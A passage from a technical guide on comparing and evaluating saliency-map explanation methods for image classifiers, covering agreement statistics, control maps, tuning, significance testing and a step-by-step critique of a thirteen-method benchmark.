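Tests with marked regions or removed pixels score each map separately. Researchers also compare two maps directly, by calculating a number such as a correlation or by viewing the heatmaps side by side. Comparing them directly requires no hand-marked regions or replacement values, but it measures only similarity, which can be low even when both maps are accurate and high when neither is.

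### Five measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely the values of two maps, $a$ and $b$, follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the pixels' ranks, and tied pixels get the average of the ranks they share. Kendall's tau takes the number of pixel pairs that both maps put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. All three measures run from −1 to 1.

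Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that two maps share. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) calls it feature agreement and ranks features by magnitude. Practitioners had told the researchers that different top features were a key sign of disagreement. The paper also defines stricter versions, in which a shared feature counts only if it has the same sign in both explanations, the same rank, or both. Requiring the same rank is too strict for photographs, because two maps could order 5,000 pixels almost identically and still give few of them the same rank. Some overlap is also expected by chance, since two random selections of 10% of the pixels share 10% of their members on average.

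Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. For one window, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The table shows all five measures for maps from the four-pixel example. The SSIM values use the four pixels as one window and omit the constants.

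| Maps compared | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Shared pixels in the top two | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude and absolute contribution | −0.95 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Signed gradient and signed contribution | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Signed contribution and Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Signed contribution and RISE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 |

Gradient magnitude and absolute contribution both describe the same linear network exactly, but their Spearman correlation is −1 because one measures sensitivity and the other measures contribution.

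The RISE map is half the contribution map plus a constant, so all three correlations are 1. SSIM is only 0.55 because it also compares the maps' averages and spreads.

### Sign, ties and smoothness

Restoring the signs in the example raises the Spearman correlation between the gradient and the contributions from −1 to 0.2. In real networks, taking absolute values can also make maps look more alike. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the Spearman correlation of the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, the maps remained similar.

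Multiplying by the input can make two absolute maps agree even when the networks' weights are opposite. If one network gives every pixel in the four-pixel image a weight of 1 and another gives every pixel a weight of −1, their contributions are $(4, 1, 0.25, 0)$ and $(-4, -1, -0.25, 0)$. The absolute values are identical, but the signed maps have a Spearman correlation of −1. Agreement between absolute maps from methods that multiply by the input is therefore partly due to the image they share.

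Ties limit how high a rank correlation can go. In the table, Grad-CAM's Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the contributions is the highest possible between a map with two tied pairs and a map without ties. In a large image, if clipping sets a share $p$ of one map to zero and the other map has no ties, the limit is about $\sqrt{1 - p^3}$. This is 0.94 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.52 when 90% are. Kendall's tau also depends on whether the software corrects for ties. The table uses tau-b, which does; without the correction, Grad-CAM's 0.82 would be 0.67.

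Ties that two maps share can raise their Spearman correlation. Suppose two maps of absolute values are zero on the same half of an image, such as a black background, and unrelated on the other half. Their expected Spearman correlation is still about 0.86, because both rank every background pixel below every other pixel. Computing the correlation only over pixels where at least one map is nonzero excludes the background.

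Smoothing tends to raise the correlation between maps that share a broad pattern. If the shared pattern has a variance of 1 and each map adds its own pixel noise with a variance of 9, the expected correlation is $1/(1+9)$, or 0.1. Averaging over blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise variance to 9/16 and raises the correlation to 0.64, provided the pattern hardly changes within a block.

Smooth maps are also more likely to correlate strongly by chance. For unrelated maps with $n$ independent values, the standard deviation of the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.004 for 50,176 pixels but 0.14 for a 7 by 7 grid, so about one in six pairs of unrelated 7 by 7 maps would correlate above 0.2 or below −0.2. Enlarging the grids doesn't reduce these chance correlations. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing saliency maps for 50 images with random masks, and the average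 similarity was close to zero. But the masks were pixel noise, and positive and negative chance correlations cancel in an average. A better check for Grad-CAM would use random grids enlarged in the same way as its maps, and report the spread as well as the average.

SSIM seems especially prone to give smooth maps high scores. In the experiment with random weights, Adebayo and colleagues saw Grad-CAM's maps change, but its SSIM stayed among the highest, close to that of guided backpropagation, whose maps didn't change. A likely reason is that they used windows 5 pixels wide. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is almost flat within such a window, so the constants in the SSIM formula dominate the comparison of variances.

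### Agreement on the same error

Two methods can agree because they share a weakness. In the masked VGG16 experiment described earlier, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both placed about a fifth of their measured strength in a strip of the image that the network could not use. Averaging the two maps would have kept this error, and a high correlation between them could have led readers to mistake it for a real result.

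*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes using consensus between explanations as a training objective. A model trained this way may well produce explanations that are easier to use, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence that they are right. Testing whether a map reflects the model still requires intervening on the model or its input.

### Agreement measured in recent studies

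The agreement between two methods depends on what the researchers rank. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on recordings with several sensor channels. Within most channels, the two methods' values over time had only a weak Spearman correlation, but their rankings of whole channels by overall importance had a very strong one.

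In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict children's cognitive scores from brain measurements. They averaged each measurement's signed saliency values over test participants, then over five rounds of cross-validation, before taking absolute values. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.96 in all the selected models. The plain gradient had little or slightly negative correlation with them, including −0.35 with integrated gradients for crystallised cognition, a measure of accumulated knowledge.

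The correlation is high partly because both methods' formulas multiply by the same input value. The order of averaging also matters, because Rahman and colleagues standardised the measurements, so a typical measurement averages close to zero across participants. In a linear model, its average contribution would be its weight times that average, which could be tiny even if the measurement mattered a great deal for each person. The correlations therefore describe net effects across a group and may not hold for an individual. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this cancellation and caution that agreement between two related methods doesn't establish that either is faithful.

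*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) compares how saliency methods rank 19 electrodes. The network classified brain recordings from 70 people with depression and 70 without. Šarčević and Frid averaged absolute saliency values over time, participants and cross-validation rounds, then ranked the electrodes by these averages. Kendall's tau between the integrated gradients and Grad-CAM rankings was 0.93. If there were no ties, the two methods ordered only 6 of the 171 pairs of electrodes differently.

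The 0.93 is weaker evidence of agreement between families than it seems. In this network, Grad-CAM gave values over time but no precise information about electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with gradient times input. The electrode ranking labelled Grad-CAM probably depends heavily on that second method, which would make the 0.93 largely a comparison of two gradient methods. They also found that patterns over time were unstable, which the electrode ranking doesn't measure.

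DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by backpropagation, had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods. Šarčević and Frid attribute the low agreement to differences in the methods' assumptions. The methods also used different references. DeepSHAP used 40 random training segments, while integrated gradients used a zero signal or noise.

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) measured agreement between networks instead of between methods. They used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. For each network, they trained the final prediction layers ten times with different random starts and data splits, then compared the ten resulting maps of each test image.

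| Network and method | Pearson correlation | IoU of the top 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins, Grad-CAM | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet161, Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Barlow Twins, LIME | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet161, LIME | 0.85 | 0.47 |

An IoU of 0.77 means that two maps share about 87% of their top pixels, so even maps with a correlation of 0.99 differ somewhat in their top pixels. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that Grad-CAM's overlap exceeds LIME's because Grad-CAM spreads similar values over large areas, or because LIME is noisier. Grad-CAM's overlap is also higher because the pretrained layers stayed fixed, so each network's ten Grad-CAM maps were weighted sums of nearly the same feature maps, apart from some channels that the researchers removed separately in each run.

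Agreement between different networks was generally weak. With a method that masks patches of several sizes, the correlations were near zero for every pair except the two VGG networks, whose maps had a correlation of 0.35. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps were also consistent across training runs, with correlations of 0.99. However, their predictions tracked image quality and were almost unrelated to authenticity once quality was accounted for, so consistent maps did not indicate that a network had learned what the researchers wanted to study.

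### Comparing heatmaps by eye

A single number can't show where two maps differ, so most papers also print the heatmaps. An absolute display shows only the magnitude of each value, on a scale from dark to bright, while a two-colour display typically uses red for positive values, blue for negative ones and a neutral colour for zero. In the four-pixel contribution map, an absolute display makes pixel 3 a quarter as bright as pixel 1, so it looks like weak support for the class. A two-colour display makes it pale blue, which shows that its contribution is negative.

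The two-colour display is better for signed maps, but it can mislead when one method discards negative values. A Grad-CAM map beside an occlusion map will contain no blue, even if some regions of the image lowered the network's score for the class.

The neutral colour also has to stay at zero. If the software stretches the colours from the lowest contribution, −0.5, to the highest, 2, the neutral colour falls at 0.75, and pixel 4, which has no influence, appears clearly blue. Re Depaolini and Hasson describe scaling their masking maps by min-max to the range −1 to 1 and reading red as positive and blue as negative. With the ordinary min-max formula, that reading is correct only if the lowest and highest values are equally far from zero. Setting the limits to plus and minus the largest absolute value keeps the neutral colour at zero. If outliers make clipping necessary, the same cap should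 apply to positive and negative values.

A shared colour scale preserves differences in strength between maps in the same units. Maps in different units need separate scales, with the range printed beside each colour bar so that readers don't compare brightness across maps.

A third picture can show where two maps overlap. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis from blood cell images, presents agreement maps, which mark regions where both methods assign high values, and separate disagreement maps. In one network, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM agreed on the centre of the parasite and differed near its outer edge. For integrated gradients and SHAP, the agreement and disagreement maps both resembled salt-and-pepper noise and were hard to interpret. Pooling the integrated gradients and SHAP maps into regions first might make the pictures more useful, but it would remove pixel detail.

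### Aggregate pictures

The choice of examples can influence a reader more than the colours, since almost any method looks good on some images and bad on others. Rao and colleagues address this with aggregate pictures, which they call AggAtt. They use the grids of four photographs described earlier, where the target is always in the same place, and proceed as follows:

1. Choose one position in the grid, such as the top left, and compute a method's map for the class shown there in every grid.
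2. Sort the maps from the best localisation score to the worst.
3. Divide them at the 2nd, 5th, 50th, 95th and 98th percentiles, which gives six groups.
4. Average the maps in each group and print the six averages in a row.

The groups at the ends are small because the methods behaved consistently on most images and differed mainly in their best and worst cases. With 2,000 maps, the best 2% would be 40 maps, and each of the two middle groups would contain 900. Rao and colleagues also show individual examples, using the map at the median position within the best or worst group to avoid hand-picking.

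The pictures showed that every method did poorly on some grids. In the worst groups, Grad-CAM and gradient times input at the last layer marked other photographs with features typical of the target class. The network may really have used those features, as with the two breeds of dog mentioned earlier.

Aggregate pictures work because the grid has a fixed layout. In ordinary photographs the objects are in different places, so averaging the maps would mostly produce a bright centre. The rule for choosing individual examples still works for photographs, with any score that ranks the maps.

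### Trust, understanding and mathematical metrics

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn anything from looking at saliency maps. Each of the 166 participants saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation). The participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps.

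In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs of one class with their saliency maps. They estimated how often a ResNet50 classified photographs of that class correctly, predicted which of six further photographs it would get right, and then rated their trust and satisfaction on five-point scales. The researchers also scored the maps with seven mathematical metrics. Bold marks the best value according to the researchers' reading of each metric. No ratings are bold because none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

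| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | **37%** | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (high is better) | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (low is better) | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
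| Monotonicity (high is better) | 0.73 | **0.83** | 0.49 |
| Energy share in the object's box (high is better) | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |
| Change under small input changes (low is better) | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Sparseness (read as low is better) | **0.43** | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy (low is better) | 10.5 | **9.3** | 10.1 |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also predicted single photographs better than the LIME group, but their lead over the guided backpropagation group was not significant. Yet guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics. Participants' trust in the maps did not reflect Grad-CAM's advantage either.

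The advantage was small, at two to three percentage points on both tasks. The study had no group without saliency maps, so it ranks the three methods but can't show that any of them improved on looking at the photographs alone. In their usual displays, Grad-CAM drew coloured areas, LIME separated out segments, and guided backpropagation mostly traced edges, so the better estimates may be partly due to the drawing style.

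Sparseness and entropy are both meant to measure how concise a map is, yet they rank the three methods in opposite orders, probably because one scale is reversed. Kares and colleagues used the Quantus software package, which computes sparseness as a Gini coefficient, so a higher value means a more concentrated map. With sparseness read this way, guided backpropagation scores best on five of the seven metrics and Grad-CAM on only one.

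Kares and colleagues also tested whether classes whose maps scored better on a metric were easier for participants to judge. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, as was a larger energy share for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Several other metrics had the opposite relationship, such as insertion for LIME, where better scores were associated with worse estimates. The researchers include sparseness among these unexpected results, but its two significant results would be in the expected direction if its scale were reversed.

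All these associations are based on 12 classes. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for some classes being harder to judge than others, so the results are probably less statistically significant than reported. The associations are too uncertain to justify replacing a user study with deletion or energy share.

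## Setting up and reporting a fair comparison

In the user study by Kares and colleagues, the mathematical tests and the participants' estimates favoured different methods. Anyone who sees such results before deciding what the maps are for can defend either method. A fair comparison therefore starts with a plan written before anyone computes a score:

1. Write down the purpose as a question, such as "Which map best shows a radiologist where the evidence is?" or "Does integrating gradients find the evidence better than averaging them?"
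2. Fix the model, images, target class and output (logit, probability or a contrast between classes). Set aside other images for tuning.
3. Score the maps in the native track, as each method normally delivers them, and in the matched track, after equalising scale, resolution and depth.
4. Choose at least two tests with different biases. Pixel removal measures something close to occlusion, for example, while energy share on a grid of photographs needs no replacement value.
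5. Run control maps that ignore the network through the same code.
6. Test whether the differences exceed the variation between images and random seeds, and between models if the claim is about models in general.
7. Report every setting and every planned result.

The plan also needs a rule for images that the network misclassifies. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses only correctly classified images, so its results don't cover mistakes, which people often want explained.

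### What each track can decide

Researchers can use the native track to choose which map to show a user, but not to explain why that map did better. They can use the matched track to test whether a difference remains once the maps have the same format, though this may mean scoring versions that nobody uses. Matching resolution first and then depth, rather than both at once, helps show which of them removes the difference.

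| Native track | Matched track | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A ahead | A ahead | A is the better choice for this purpose, and the matched properties don't explain its whole lead |
| A ahead | no clear difference | use A in its usual form, but don't credit its formula |
| no clear difference | A ahead | A's usual format may hide an advantage; consider the matched version |
| A ahead | B ahead | use A in its usual form; B is better only under the matched conditions |

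Finding no clear difference between methods does not prove that they are equal, especially with few images. If two tests disagree within one track, averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. Which test counts more should depend on the purpose in step 1.

### Control maps

Each control gives a different kind of uninformative map a chance to score well:

- A random map has an independent random value at every pixel.
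- A smoothed random map shows how much smoothness alone is worth.
- A centred blob shows how much a map gains just by marking the middle of the picture.
- An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, which often outline objects.

In the four-pixel example, the edge detector assigns each pixel the absolute difference in brightness from its right-hand neighbour, and assigns the last pixel zero. Its map is $(3, 0.75, 0.25, 0)$. The blob is $(0.5, 1, 1, 0.5)$. The table shows the share of energy in the left half (higher is better) and the area under the deletion curve with black as the replacement (lower is better).

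| Map | Energy share | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 1 | 0.19 |
| RISE | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.23 | 2.19 |
| Random map, average | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Centred blob, ties averaged | 0.5 | 1.63 |
| Edge detector | 0.94 | 0.31 |

The edge detector beats RISE on energy share and beats gradient magnitude on both tests, even though it doesn't use the network's weights. It does well because the pixel with the most contrast happens to contribute the most. Reversing the sign of every weight would reverse the contributions but leave the edge map unchanged.

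The weight-randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues applies this idea to real networks. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* recommends running it before the full comparison, on the same data, with signed values. In its experiments, Score-CAM and XRAI failed on many datasets, although their developers had reported that they passed. Score-CAM's developers had only inspected the maps by eye, and XRAI's had tested only one dataset, of handwritten digits. A comparison should report the rank correlations themselves because the pass mark is arbitrary. The study allows a correlation of up to 0.2 in its main experiment and 0.05 in a worked example.

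Some tests can't distinguish real maps from controls. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* reports one test that failed to separate random pixel selection from real methods, and another that separated them clearly only on a vision transformer. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperformed established methods on existing tests. A map that marks the whole image is a useful extra control for Average Drop, because multiplying the image by it changes nothing and so earns a perfect score.

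If a control matches a real method, the test gives no support for that method. The method may still be right, and a test with a known answer, such as the disconnected photographs in DiFull, can help determine whether it is.

### Fourteen tests and three dummy maps

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues examined the tests used to evaluate saliency methods. They applied 14 tests to nine saliency methods, including RISE, integrated gradients and several CAM methods, and to three dummies: a random map, an edge detector and a centred blob. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

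They averaged each test's scores over the images and used Kendall's tau to compare how the tests ranked the maps. They called two tests potentially redundant if tau was above 0.9. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so without ties a tau of 0.97 means two tests order only one pair differently.

| Tests compared | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
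| Largest and average change in the map under small input changes | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Change after randomising weights and change after switching class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | 0.82 | 0.73 | not significant |

One test from each of the first two rows is enough. Sparseness and entropy agree almost perfectly, which also supports the suspicion that Kares and colleagues read one of those scales backwards.

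The last row compares two faithfulness tests, which change parts of the image and check whether the output responds as the map predicts. No two faithfulness tests agreed significantly on all three networks. Fine-grained gradient maps usually score best on some of these tests, so Stassin and colleagues suggest using those tests only to compare methods that produce similar maps. Matching the maps' resolution is another way to deal with this bias.

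The dummies exposed several weaknesses:

- On ResNet-50, deleting single pixels and deleting patches both gave the random map a good rank.
- A test of whether the output rises steadily as pixels return ranked the blob best or worst, depending on the dataset.
- One stability test ranked the edge detector among the best, although small input changes can create new edges.
- The random map did well on the randomisation tests, because it changes on every run whether or not the network does.

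The blob ranked well for stability because it never changes, so a stability score means little without a test of faithfulness. No faithfulness test consistently ranked all three dummies poorly.

Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random replacement. Patch deletion ranked the maps similarly each time, with tau above 0.85, but for single-pixel deletion, tau between two replacements sometimes fell below 0.2. They recommend using several replacements, which agrees with Picard and colleagues' findings for deletion.

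*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* instead advises choosing one suitable replacement, because different versions of a test gave highly correlated scores. For deletion, the correlation between scores with constant and blurred replacements was 0.87. However, the study computes these correlations separately for each saliency method and then averages them. If a new replacement raised every Grad-CAM score by 0.2 and left the occlusion scores unchanged, each method's correlation would still be 1, but the ranking of the two methods could reverse. Using several replacements is therefore safer when comparing methods.

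### Giving every method the same chance

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured how much saliency maps depend on their settings. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, sliding-window occlusion gave a blank map with windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels, because the rest of the ball remained visible. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the window until it was larger than the ball.

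In a test on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, changing the size of a 53-pixel window by one pixel hardly altered the maps, but on ordinary networks the localisation error for a single image varied by about 10% of its average. Averaging scores over the whole dataset hid much of this variation.

For LIME, changing the number of superpixels caused 130 times as much variation in the average insertion score as changing the random seed. The seed matters more for a single map than this ratio suggests, because averaging over 1,735 images shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 42, whereas changing the number of superpixels can shift all the scores in the same direction.

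*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists this sensitivity to settings as a separate measure, citing six works from 2019 to 2021. *o-MEGA* (2025) automatically searches for good settings for methods that explain text models. Its options include taking absolute values, so a search can also change what a map means.

Recent comparisons of image methods handle tuning differently. *ConEx* uses the settings recommended by each method's developers and calls this a fair comparison. These settings are easy to reproduce, but they may have been chosen for other networks and tests, whereas a new method's developers usually tune it for their own experiments. *Playing the Network Backward* selects each method's settings once for localisation and once for faithfulness, then scores them on 565 separate test images. This shows the best each method can do on each test, but the two scores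 may come from different maps. A user who needs one map should see both scores for the same settings.

Separate tuning images matter because the highest score among many settings is partly due to luck. If 20 settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. With two settings, the excess is about 0.6. Scoring the chosen setting on new images removes this excess.

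Window size, target layer and smoothing noise change what a map shows, so each method should get the same number of trials on the tuning images to choose them. Mask count and integration steps mainly control numerical error, so they should be increased on the same images until the map stops changing, rather than chosen to get the highest score. Methods with the same number of trials can still take different amounts of computing time, so the results table should list time in a separate column. It should also show the scores for default settings beside the tuned ones.

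### Differences larger than noise

Some images are easy for every method and others are hard, so a test should compare two methods image by image. Suppose method A scores 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 on three images, and method B scores 0.28, 0.47 and 0.66. The average difference is 0.03. In an unpaired t-test, its standard error is 0.16 because the images vary so much, so the difference is not significant. A paired test uses only the differences on each image, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the standard error of their mean is 0.006.

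Aksoy used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate. It suits scores with a few extreme values better than a t-test. Aksoy also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which reduces the risk of chance findings when making many comparisons. With $m$ comparisons and a significance level of 0.05, the smallest p-value has to be at most $0.05/m$, the next at most $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one exceeds its threshold.

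With thousands of images, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so it helps to also report the probability of superiority, the share of images on which one method beats the other. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses this measure to compare DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, which takes much less computation. DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images in most tests, but worse on most images of handwritten digits.

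Tests across images support conclusions about more images for the same network. For a claim about networks in general, the Friedman test ranks the methods within each network and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test treats two methods as different when their average ranks are further apart than

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of networks, and $q$ comes from a table. Nishankar and colleagues compared eleven methods on eight networks, which gives a critical difference of 5.34 when the largest possible difference is 10. Getting it down to 2 would take about 57 networks. With three methods and eight networks, it is 1.17 out of a possible 2. Two sizes of the same architecture count as two networks in the formula, but they are weaker evidence than two unrelated ones.

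Methods that use random sampling, such as RISE and LIME, should be run with several seeds. Each image's scores should be averaged across seeds before the statistical test, because five seeds on 500 images do not give 2,500 independent results. Nishankar and colleagues used one seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. Retraining the network with different seeds measures the variation due to training, which matters if the claim is about an architecture rather than one trained model.

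The Friedman test also requires a score for every method on every network. Nishankar and colleagues left out two methods that ran on only one of their eight networks. Giving such methods a zero or the last rank would treat their inability to run as evidence that they explain badly. A second analysis, restricted to the networks where every method runs, can include them if enough networks remain.

### What to report

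In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency maps and similar explanations. They do not present it as an agreed standard. The checklist covers a single method well, but a comparison across method families needs more detail. For example, the checklist has no separate item for layer choice, and a comparison has to report both the replacement value used to make the map and the one used to test it.

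| | The checklist asks for | Add for a comparison across families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | model, training and output explained | target class; whether all methods explain the same output |
| 2 | what counts as a feature, and any processing before display | native resolution, sign rule and channel pooling, for scores as well as pictures |
| 3 | reference image or distribution | whether the methods share it |
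| 4 | what a missing feature means | replacement values in the method and in the test |
| 5 | integration path or sampling design | layer, window size and spacing, mask count |
| 6 | mathematical properties the method satisfies | any that rescaling or smoothing removes, such as completeness |
| 7 | numerical error, samples and seeds | tuning budget, tuning images and computing time |
| 8 | results of randomising weights or training labels | the same similarity measure for every method |
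| 9 | at least one faithfulness and one stability test | both tracks, all controls and the treatment of ties |
| 10 | known weaknesses in this setting | methods that could not run, and why |

### A specimen for three methods

Sarpong and Commey fill in their checklist for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, using the logit of the predicted class, a heavily blurred reference image and 200 steps. The sample plan below extends that example to Grad-CAM and occlusion, and contains settings but no results.

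The shared settings are:

- Purpose: find which map best identifies the regions that support the network's answer.
- Images: 1,000 random ImageNet validation photographs for the final test and 200 others for tuning, including misclassified ones.
- Output: the logit of the predicted class, with a second run on its probability.
- Removal test: delete 32-pixel squares in both orders, replacing them with black, the mean colour or patches from other photographs.
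- Localisation test: energy share on 500 two-by-two grids of photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence.
- Stability test: the average change in the map under small input changes, reported separately.
- Controls: random, smoothed random, blob, edge detector and whole image, plus a network with random weights.

| | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
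| Quantity | activations weighted by average gradients | drop in the logit | contribution to the difference from the reference |
| Reference or replacement | none | blurred image | blurred image |
| Native layer | last convolutional layer | input | input |
| Native resolution | 7 × 7 | 27 × 27 | 224 × 224 |
| Channel pooling | weighted sum of 2,048 feature maps | hides all colours together | signed sum over colours |
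| Sign rule | negative sums become zero | keep signs | keep signs |
| Default computation | one forward and one partial backward pass | 16-pixel window moved by 8; 730 runs | 200 steps |
| Eight settings to try | outputs of the last eight residual blocks | four window sizes, each with two spacings | eight noise levels, including none |
| Matched resolution | 7 × 7 | average to 7 × 7 | average to 7 × 7 |
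| Matched depth | end of the third stage, 14 × 14 | hide one cell at a time in the same layer | same layer, summed over its 1,024 feature maps |
| Known weakness | can mark regions the network doesn't use | can miss evidence that appears twice | depends on the reference image |

In the matched track, negative values are set to zero in all three maps, because Grad-CAM already discards them. At the matched depth, occlusion and integrated gradients use the blurred image's activations as the reference. If the search selects a nonzero noise level, the report should call the method SmoothGrad-IG.

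The matched depth is deliberately not the last convolutional layer, because with zeros as the reference, all three methods would give the same map there before clipping (for the reason given earlier for ResNet18).

The plan compares three pairs of methods on the removal and localisation tests under three conditions: native, matched resolution and matched depth. That makes 18 comparisons, after averaging the removal scores over the three replacements. Under the Holm–Bonferroni correction, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0028 for any difference to count as significant. The results should show each replacement separately, because an average can hide a reversal in the ranking. A clear winner would be the best of these three methods for this trained ResNet-50, and other networks would need their own runs.

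## A benchmark of thirteen methods checked step by step

The steps for planning a comparison also work for checking a finished one. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues is a good one to check because they cover all three families, report the score for almost every combination of method and network, and discuss several weaknesses in their own work. They ran thirteen methods on eight pretrained networks, or backbones, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines.

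Six of the methods use gradients, two are CAM methods (Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++), and three are occlusion methods (a sliding window, RISE and LIME). The last two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, trace attention inside a transformer and were run only on ViT-B/16, the plainest transformer in the benchmark.

### What the design held equal

| Setting | Same for every method? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Images and target | yes | 224 by 224 pixels; the predicted class |
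| Rescaling | yes, according to the paper | absolute value, then min-max |
| Output explained | unclear | the gradient formulas use the logit, but the description of occlusion refers to the probability |
| Native resolution | no | 7 by 7 for CAM on most backbones, every pixel for gradient methods |
| Depth explained | no | the last feature map for CAM on most backbones, the whole network for the other two families |
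| Settings | standard ones | no search over CAM layers; no window size or mask count given |

This is a native-track comparison with a shared rescaling rule, so it can't show whether one formula is better than another.

The sparseness scores cast doubt on the rescaling. A map whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a sparseness of about 0.33, but RISE scored between 0.02 and 0.04 on all eight backbones. After min-max scaling, a score that low would require nearly every pixel to be close to the maximum. More likely, RISE's positive offset was still present when the software computed the score.

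### How many images the scores represent

With 1,000 images, about half of the pointing game scores should end in an odd digit when rounded to two decimals. In the columns for the last five backbones, 53 of the 55 scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. The exceptions are 0.55 for Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.65 for GradientSHAP on MaxViT-S.

The faithfulness correlations for the same five backbones suggest a similar number of images. Scores for single images typically have a standard deviation of 0.234. If no method had a real effect, averages over 1,000 images would typically lie 0.007 from zero, and averages over 50 images 0.033. The printed averages lie 0.036 from zero, close to the figure for 50 images.

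Neither pattern proves that the researchers used fewer images, but the raw output should show how many they used. A pointing score of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.013 with 1,000 images and 0.057 with 50, so many of the smaller differences between methods may be noise.

GradientSHAP's row also needs checking. Its robustness and sparseness scores on the seven backbones other than ResNet-50 all have a zero in the third decimal place, which suggests that someone rounded them or took them from a different run.

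### From boxes to exact masks

Nishankar and colleagues first played the pointing game with the box around each object as the target. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and random points hit them 61% of the time. The researchers then computed the energy share inside each object's exact outline, which covers only 18% of the image on average, and used this share as their main localisation score.

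The table shows both scores for Grad-CAM and VarGrad. VarGrad adds noise to the image many times and records how much each pixel's gradient varies.

| Backbone | Type | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy share | VarGrad, pointing | VarGrad, energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | plain transformer | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
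| Swin-B | attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
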